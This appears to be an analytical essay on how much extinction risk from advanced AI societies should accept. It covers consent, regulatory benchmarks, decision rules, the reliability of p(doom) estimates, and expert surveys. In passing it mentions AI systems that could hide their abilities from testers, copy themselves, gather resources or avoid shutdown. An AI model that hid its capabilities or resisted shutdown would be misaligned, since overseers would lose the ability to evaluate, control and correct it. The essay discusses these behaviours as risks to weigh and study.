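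The same complaint applies to some of Bostrom's numbers. He estimates that the future could hold at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, mostly as minds running on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's figure is equivalent to 10²⁰ lives, but his assumptions imply 10³⁰.) Someone choosing between that tiny cut in risk and saving a billion people for certain should then choose the cut. Bostrom says only that one might argue this. He recommends maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but calls this principle "at best" a rule of thumb.

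One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but any such limit is arbitrary. Another is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter, but this implies that beyond some point extra lives hardly count. Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem in practice by basing government policy on what present citizens would pay.

The complaint is weak when the risk of catastrophe is 1%. People insure their homes against less likely events, and the safety rules in the first section deal with risks of 1 in 1,000 a year or less. If we ignored 1% risks on principle, we would have to abolish most public safety rules. A 1% risk also matters without astronomical stakes, since it amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

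Whether to act depends on the chance that acting will prevent the catastrophe, which can be much smaller than the risk itself. Suppose the risk is 1% and an international programme would remove a tenth of it. The programme then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 10,000 researchers contribute equally, each has a 1 in 10 million chance. Some people would call it fanatical to choose a career for a chance that small.

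The answer depends partly on whether one judges each researcher's work separately or the programme as a whole. If every researcher ignored chances of 1 in 10 million, nobody would join, and a programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone would never start. Voters are in a similar position, since one vote almost never decides an election. It makes more sense to judge the whole programme and then ask whether each person is doing a useful share of it. Even judged alone, a researcher with a 1 in 10 million chance of saving everyone would save 800 of the people now alive in expectation, without counting future generations.

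This defence applies only if the programme has a real chance of working and each person makes success more likely. It doesn't justify a speculative project supported only by a guess that it might lower the risk by a billionth of a percentage point. Nobody can tell such an effect from zero, or from an equally small increase in risk. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ lives therefore increases the possible harm as much as the hoped-for benefit.

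## Why some reject trading catastrophe against benefits

The calculations so far add up gains and losses across people, so a large enough benefit to some can outweigh a risk of death to others. Some philosophers and scientists reject this method when everyone is in danger. They hold that a favourable expected value doesn't entitle anybody to expose all of humanity to a serious risk of death. In their view, the people at risk must agree to it unless the risk is extremely small.

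### Choosing for other people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, asks what gives those who want to speed up AI the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us" (interviewed in Whitworth 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the same complaint with a story about a family in a taxi. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks a company about to release a powerful new AI model has even more reason for restraint, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the company,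 unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

The taxi story doesn't quite isolate the issue of consent, because the jump also has negative expected value. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of about five months of life. Suppose instead that the family is on its way to a treatment that would give each of them ten more years, and will miss it if the taxi stops. The jump is now an excellent bet, but most people would still think the driver has to ask. Doctors follow the same rule. A patient may choose risky surgery, which Bostrom compares to superintelligence, but a surgeon who operates without her consent wrongs her even if the odds are good. A developer of superintelligence chooses for eight billion people, including many who would refuse and many who are too young to answer.

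Häggström finds one earlier case of people risking everyone's lives. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. It released the model even though it also said the risks needed more research.

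Requiring everyone's agreement would stop far too many projects, since a single objector could block a dam or a power station. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks informed consent should require a veto, because anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concedes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't fit large engineering projects. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

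If 60% of people vote to accept a risk of extinction, the other 40% face it too. Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) proposes a different test from majority approval, based on a right not to have others put one's health or property at risk. Others may override that right only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this test because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI development meets it less easily because a few companies create the risk and most people create none in return. It would come closer if everyone shared in the gains and outsiders had some control over the danger. But the test doesn't set a maximum probability, so two people who agree with it could still disagree about whether a 1% risk is acceptable.

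A right not to be put at risk can't cover every risk, however small. Even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Häggström wouldn't object to an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He gives that toll great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses. He declines to name his limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

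### What developers stand to gain and lose

Consent matters more when the people who decide gain more than the people who bear the risk. Suppose the world would lose $1,000 trillion in a catastrophe, and a new AI system would add $1 trillion. The formula from the first section, 1 − A/B, gives the world an acceptable risk of 1 − 1,000/1,001, or 0.1%. The company that built the system is worth $1 trillion and would keep a tenth of the gain. If its directors consider only the company's value, their acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.1, or 9%. They would lose the whole company in a catastrophe, but that is a thousandth of what the world would lose.

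Competition further raises the risk the directors would accept. Suppose rivals are building similar systems, so that holding back would remove only a tenth of the risk p. Holding back is then worth (1 − 0.9p) × $1 trillion to the company, and going ahead is worth (1 − p) × $1.1 trillion. Going ahead is better at any risk below 50%. Between 9% and 50%, each company would go ahead even though it would be better off if all of them held back.

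In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman describes the heads of the AI companies as stuck in this kind of prisoner's dilemma. He reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. Another chief executive told Russell that governments won't act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he considers such a disaster the best case. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't. One large company outside an agreement may be enough to keep the others racing.

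The example leaves out that extinction would also kill the directors and their families. People who are already rich have little to gain from more money, so a purely selfish director should be cautious. Häggström therefore looks for motives beyond market pressure. Developers may believe that someone else will build the technology if they don't, that humanity is safer if their company gets there first, or that they can handle the danger. He suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do. Even a developer who sincerely thinks he is saving the world is risking other people's lives on his own judgement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing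 us all*.

### Limits for reactors, aircraft and factories

Governments already restrict the risks that companies impose on the public. The table gives benchmarks from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles*, American and European guidance on aircraft systems, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Regulators use most of these figures as guides to judgement, so exceeding one isn't automatically illegal.

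| Regulator | Event | Benchmark | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor per year |
| British nuclear | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000, with an aim of 1 in 10 million | per site per year |
| US and European aviation | Any one kind of system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | per flight hour |
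| HSE | Death of a member of the public from an industrial activity | at most 1 in 10,000; below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable | per person per year |
| HSE | A single accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | per site per year |

The units make a large difference. The aviation figure applies to each kind of failure, and the guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 such kinds, which together may cause one disaster in 10 million flight hours. The HSE's figure for accidents that kill 50 people amounts to 0.01 expected deaths per site per year. If the HSE allowed the same number of expected deaths from an event that killed eight billion people, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. But no single factory offers benefits like those people hope for from AI, so the comparison supports a strict limit more than an exact number.

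### Russell's limit for AI

PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell's December 2025 testimony, in which he put the extinction risk that humanity would accept as reasonable "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wants the danger from AI to be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets, about one in a million per century, works out to the same yearly figure. Russell gave Whitworth a range that goes down to one in a billion.

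This limit applies to the whole world's risk per year. Because extinction kills everyone, it also caps each person's yearly risk of dying this way at a hundredth of the level the HSE calls broadly acceptable. That is at most 80 expected deaths a year worldwide.

Russell usually argues by comparing AI with nuclear power, but the comparison needs some care because reports of his figure differ and nuclear standards cover different kinds of accident. At a summit in New Delhi, he said that European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives his figure for a meltdown as one in a million. One in 10 million matches the British aim for accidents that kill at least 100 people, but it is 1,000 times stricter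 than the American benchmark for core damage, which need not kill anyone.

The gap between Russell's limit and current estimates also depends on the period each covers. When company heads speak of a 10% or 25% risk, they mean a total, not a yearly rate. A 10% risk spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times Russell's limit. Over a decade it is about 1% a year, or a million times the limit. He gave Whitworth the same range, but in New Delhi he said AI was off by "a factor of 10 to 50 million", which seems to compare a total risk with a yearly limit. Correcting this hardly affects his conclusion, since even a 0.01% risk over a century would be 100 times his limit.

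His limit is much stricter than cost-benefit analysis would require if it counted only people now alive. At $10 million per life, 80 expected deaths a year equal a loss of $800 million, far less than the trillions the technology might add to the world economy. To defend the limit, he has to appeal either to the value of future generations or to the principle that nobody may impose a noticeable risk on everyone.

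Even people who care about future generations might find a limit of one in 100 million too strict. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, as in the earlier examples, it takes almost 350 years to reach that limit. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, there is a 29% chance that one of them does so during the wait. The launch rule would accept a 2% risk after 65 years instead. However, Russell thinks a different design could make superintelligence safe, though the path to it is long and difficult. He doesn't expect slow improvement of current systems to make it safe.

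He also cares more about proof than about speed. He told NDTV that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that developers can pass only by showing that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must, and he reads Amodei's proposal as a call for one. In a statement to the US Senate, Russell likewise placed the burden of proof on developers. For now, such a rule would probably stop the most advanced systems. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and that a capable system might hide its abilities from the testers.

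### Never bet everything

The writer Scott Alexander takes his argument from gambling in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The Kelly rule gives the share of her money a gambler should stake when she can bet repeatedly. If she wins an even-money bet with probability p, that share is 2p − 1, so at a 60% chance of winning she should stake 20%. The table shows what happens if she starts with $1,000 and makes ten such bets.

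| Stake each time | Result with six wins and four losses | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,223 | $1,480 |
| 40% | $976 | $2,159 |
| 100% | $0 | $6,192 |

Staking everything has by far the highest average payoff, but that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance that she wins ten times in a row, and she ends up with nothing if she loses even once.

Alexander regards most technologies as good bets with limited stakes. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered. He agrees with Aaronson that the campaign against nuclear power was a mistake, because it left the world burning more fossil fuel. But he argues that building a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If people try ten inventions like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going well, they will probably end up rich and mostly safe. If they try ten like AI at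 the same odds, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

The Kelly rule doesn't carry over directly to one irreversible choice. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten explains, its advantage appears over many rounds, when a gambler who follows it almost certainly finishes ahead of one who doesn't. For a single bet, the rule gives the highest expected well-being only if well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. Having nothing is then infinitely bad, so no odds short of certainty justify staking everything. For humanity, that would rule out any technology with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. Alexander doesn't go that far, since he thinks the first vaccinations were worth some risk of extinction. Jones could use logarithmic utility and still accept a 33% risk because he counted death as a finite loss.

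One reader objects that refusing to develop a technology is the real all-in bet. Another says researchers can divide the work into small bets and stop if some go badly. Small bets are sensible while people would survive any failure, but they offer much less protection once a system could kill everyone, because the first failure could leave no one to stop the work. Refusal isn't all-in in the same way, since people who wait can still decide to develop the technology later.

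Alexander's concern about repeated bets applies to AI, because companies keep releasing new models. Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's 2% to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. For the total risk across those 35 releases to stay at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. But the risks may not be independent. If they all depend on whether the same safety method works, surviving the early releases would be evidence that later ones are safer.

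### Precaution against catastrophe

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, offers a more moderate reason to go beyond expected value. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he criticises the strong precautionary principle, under which regulators must block anything that might do serious harm until someone proves it safe. A ban can also do serious harm, so the principle would forbid both a technology and a ban on it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators should give full weight to unlikely disasters, which people tend to neglect, and should sometimes pay more than the expected loss to prevent them, as homeowners do when they buy insurance. How much more depends on what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create.

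Suppose a $1 trillion safety programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If American lives are valued at $3.4 quadrillion in total, the expected benefit is $340 billion, so the programme fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A government willing to pay three times the expected loss as insurance would approve the programme, because it would pay up to $1.02 trillion.

Sunstein's principle is harder to apply to a halt, because a halt might also lead to the deaths of many people whom safe superintelligence could have saved. They wouldn't have consented to a ban, just as the rest of humanity hasn't consented to the race. A defender of consent can answer that a developer who waits kills nobody, while one who launches might kill everyone. This answer is weaker for a government, which would be forcibly preventing people from building something that could save them. The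 better answer is that a government can lift a ban if it proves mistaken, but nobody can reverse extinction. That favours a temporary halt over a permanent one, although people whom superintelligence could have saved would still die during a temporary halt.

### What people say they would accept

If the decision needs public consent, it matters what risk the public would accept. In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, half said they wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). In Bostrom's simplest model, the 20 years alone would justify a 33% risk.

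In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI for ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. At current death rates, about 8% of the world's people die in ten years, more than the 4.5 percentage points of risk that the ten-year delay removes. The respondents may therefore care about more than the number of people alive today who survive, or they may doubt that AI would save many of those who would die during the delay.

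These answers support Häggström's guess that most people would refuse a gamble like Bostrom's. They give less support to Russell's yearly limit. Half the respondents refused a 1% risk, but the other half would presumably accept one for benefits that large, and 1% is a million times his limit. Yet 94% also said that AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Some people who did not refuse the 1% risk must also have said this, so people's stated limits seem to depend heavily on whether the question mentions the benefits. The survey also covered only one country and asked about catastrophe in general, not specifically extinction.

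## Why some say the probabilities cannot guide policy

A limit such as Russell's one in 100 million a year is useful only if somebody can tell whether the risk from AI exceeds it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't rely on any published estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, though they don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts.

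Their reason is partly political. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone whose forecast leads to a restriction owes the public an explanation. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. Similarly, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom of California and several members of Congress opposed a state AI safety bill because it addressed dangers nobody had yet observed.

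### Where a probability could come from

Most estimates of risk come from past frequencies. An insurer works out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by 20%. There is no such group for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only today's systems.

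A good theory can make up for missing data. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. The unknowns with AI are future inventions and how people will govern them. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the result.

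That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork in this case. In one forecasting tournament, the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from experienced forecasters. As a reader of their essay pointed out, it is often unclear how much protective effort an estimate assumes. If people were sure to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be near zero, but only while they kept up the effort. Similarly, a government that treats a low p(doom) as a reason to do nothing could make that estimate wrong.

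### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster scores better. Under another, it would take a trillion.

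These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck with the questions hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. Checking one forecaster's probabilities directly takes far fewer questions. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is 1 in 10,000. If she were right, about three of them should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance of none happening. So if none happens, she has probably been exaggerating the chances.

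A forecaster's general habit of overestimating rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But the test would have to use events like bank failures or epidemics, and a forecaster who judges those well could still be badly wrong about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds because no past event is similar enough to superintelligence to test forecasters on.

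Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasts of AI risk to be too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts an event at 0% and then sees it happen, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That argument concerns who must justify restrictions, and it gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

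### Errors near zero

An error of one percentage point matters far more when the true risk is tiny. Suppose the true risk is 0.01% but experts report 1%. The safety programme in the first section, which would remove a tenth of the risk to American lives valued at $3.4 quadrillion, would be worth up to $3.4 trillion at 1% but only $34 billion at 0.01%. The error raises the justified spending a hundredfold, whereas reporting 21% instead of 20% would raise it by only 5%.

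People are also bad at telling small probabilities apart. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Underestimating the risk can cost more than overestimating it. If the programme costs $1 trillion and the true risk is 0.01%, a government that pays for it wastes about $970 billion. If the true risk is 1% and the government rejects the programme because experts reported 0.01%, it gives up a net benefit of $2.4 trillion.

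### Policies for more than one future

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to change society over decades too, and people to stay in control of it, but they admit they can't be certain.

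A government that doesn't know whether AI is a normal technology faces a dilemma. If it is, letting anyone download powerful models helps by spreading the means of defence and stopping a few companies from becoming too powerful. But it could be disastrous if one of those models turned out to be an uncontrollable superintelligence. Keeping AI in a few closely watched companies reduces that danger, but it concentrates power and leaves fewer people with the means of defence.

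They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. Most of these policies build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Examples are research on AI risks, early warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds screening of synthetic biology orders and tests of the computer defences of hospitals and power grids. These two measures would be useful even if attackers never used AI.

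They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it or banning models that anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation was possible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they think restrictions could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for only a few months unless governments kept tightening them. A country that relied on restrictions would also be very vulnerable if someone stole a model or found a cheap way to train one. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It eventually gave up, and encryption became essential to online banking.

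This is a good argument against restricting a model that rivals will soon match. It is weaker against an international agreement not to build a far more capable system that nobody has yet, because there would be no such system to copy or steal.

Some of their recommendations also fail their own test of robustness, because they would not be safe in every future. They advise governments to promote competition and open releases "cautiously", but admit that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. That advice makes sense only to someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, or that governments would have time to change course.

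Some people who reject their picture of AI still accept much of their advice. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal, since it would be dangerous to slow down defences while adversaries improve their weapons. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar strategy from RAND, an American research organisation. The strategy recommends that the United States keep its options open by spending money now, including on safety research, ways to verify future agreements, and emergency plans. *Radical Optionality*, another proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that delaying action also has risks.

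A policy that helps in every future can still be too weak for the worst one. Whistleblower protection, for example, won't stop a superintelligence, and people who expect one soon often want much stronger measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and neither side can settle this disagreement by looking for policies that everyone already supports.

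### Whether their view changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still seem to think the probabilities are useless for policy. *At a glance*, their list of main essays, describes the 2024 essay as foundational. But they have become more open to some restrictions. In 2025 they listed export controls on AI hardware as an example of nonproliferation. In May 2026 they called US chip controls a modest intervention that reasonable people can disagree about, and said that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

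The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In a note that September, he went further and said that a fully closed loop could upset the balance of control between people and AI. He called it arguably a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He still doubts that such a loop would necessarily lead to superintelligence.

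A rule against closed loops would be precautionary, because nobody has yet run one. People with very different fears might support such a rule. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee who worries about excessive limits on using AI to improve AI, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development.

### Acting without a trusted number

A government that rejects the probabilities still has to decide whether to act. If it turns down the $1 trillion programme but accepts the other figures in the calculation, it is acting as though the risk were below the programme's action threshold of 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement about the risk themselves when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader of their 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are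 unnecessary, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

They could answer that a government needs better reasons to forbid something than to allow it. This is a fair argument against bans, but not against spending on research, which they support anyway. It also overlooks the people developers put at risk, who arguably deserve a justification too.

Great uncertainty is not a reason to assume a low risk either. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the true risk is 0.01%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the figure she thinks most likely, and she hasn't made a mistake. Her 10% chance is also a guess, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, but leaving it out would amount to guessing that the chance is zero.

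Many decisions don't need a precise figure. Suppose people agree only that the risk is between 0.5% and 20%. The table compares the $1 trillion programme with a long halt that would halve the risk and cost $170 trillion in lost benefits. The halt is justified only if the risk is above 10%. All the figures are illustrative.

| Risk of catastrophe | Net benefit of the programme | Net benefit of the halt |
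|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.7 trillion | −$161.5 trillion |
| 5% | $16 trillion | −$85 trillion |
| 10% | $33 trillion | zero |
| 20% | $67 trillion | $170 trillion |

The programme is worthwhile across the whole range, but the halt could bring a huge gain or a huge loss. Someone who thought the two ends of the range equally likely would use the average, 10.25%, and narrowly approve the halt, but if they gave the lower end a 60% chance, they would use 8.3% and reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is most serious for measures like the halt, which are also the most restrictive.

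They might also object that nobody has justified the 0.5% figure. If the risk were 0.01%, the $1 trillion programme would not be worth its cost. A $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would still be worth it, because its break-even risk is about 0.003%.

### Minimising the worst outcome or the greatest regret

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities. One is to pick the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Another is to minimise the greatest possible regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances.

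These rules can lead to different policies when delay also causes deaths. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence today is either 0.5% or 20%, and nobody can say which is more likely. A ten-year delay would halve the risk, but about 8% of people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose also that a successful launch today would have saved them all. The table shows the expected share of people now alive who would die under each policy, in a catastrophe or during the delay.

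| Policy | If the risk is 0.5% | If the risk is 20% | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.5% | 20% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Wait ten years | 8.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 7.7 points |

Minimising the worst result favours waiting, because its worst result is 17.2%, compared with 20% for launching. Minimising regret favours launching, because launching loses at most 2.8 percentage points more lives than waiting, if the risk is really 20%, while waiting loses 7.7 points more than launching if the risk is 0.5%.

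The two rules disagree only if the delay removes between about 35% and 76% of the risk. Above that range both favour waiting, and below it both favour launching. If future generations count in full, both rules favour waiting even when the delay removes only half the risk.

Both rules have obvious weaknesses. The first ranks policies only by their worst case, so it favors a policy that slightly improves that case even if it makes every other case far worse. It also can't rank the policies if people apply it to single outcomes instead of levels of risk, because everyone might die under either policy. Under the second rule, adding a third option can change the ranking of the other two, even if nobody would choose the third.

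Both rules also require someone to choose the range. If its upper end were 30% instead of 20%, the greatest regret would be 8.2 points for launching now and 7.7 for waiting, so the second rule would favour waiting too. People who disagree about p(doom) could therefore continue the same argument over where to set the upper end.

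## What the odds are thought to be

Published estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity or its prospects run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Some of that spread is real disagreement. The rest arises because people are estimating different events over different periods and assuming different policies.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

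The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The question has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so these figures probably overstate how likely respondents think extinction alone is.

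*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in October 2023 the same question had a mean answer of 16.2% and a median of 5%. That survey had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. The two-point rise in the mean is a better guide to how far opinion moved than the doubling of the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and if slightly more than half do, it jumps to 10%.

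The wording of the questions also affects the estimates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) gave different versions of the 2023 questions to randomly chosen groups. One group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Its median answer was 10%, twice the answer to the general question, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

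Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it casts some doubt on how much thought the 5% reflects. A suggestion in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the results, is that many people write 5%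 when they mean "small chance, don't know".

When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The survey's response rate was only 4%. Its result is compatible with the earlier finding, because someone can put the risk at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which they already see.

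All these answers predate the events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, which the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of 103 researchers, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and respondents could have meant almost any probability by "plausible".

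### What forecasters answer

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament on existential risk in 2022 with 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. FRI defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates were hardly any closer after months of argument.

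Even the lower figure, the median superforecaster's, is just high enough to justify the $1 trillion programme in the first section, which removes a tenth of the risk and has an action threshold of about 0.3%.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI tried to find out why the gap persists. They brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

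The groups mostly agreed about the next few years. They disagreed about the longer run and about how much evidence it takes to believe in something that has never happened. The worried group put the chance of AI causing severe harm, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics apparently had stronger doubts about disaster coming this century than about AI being dangerous.

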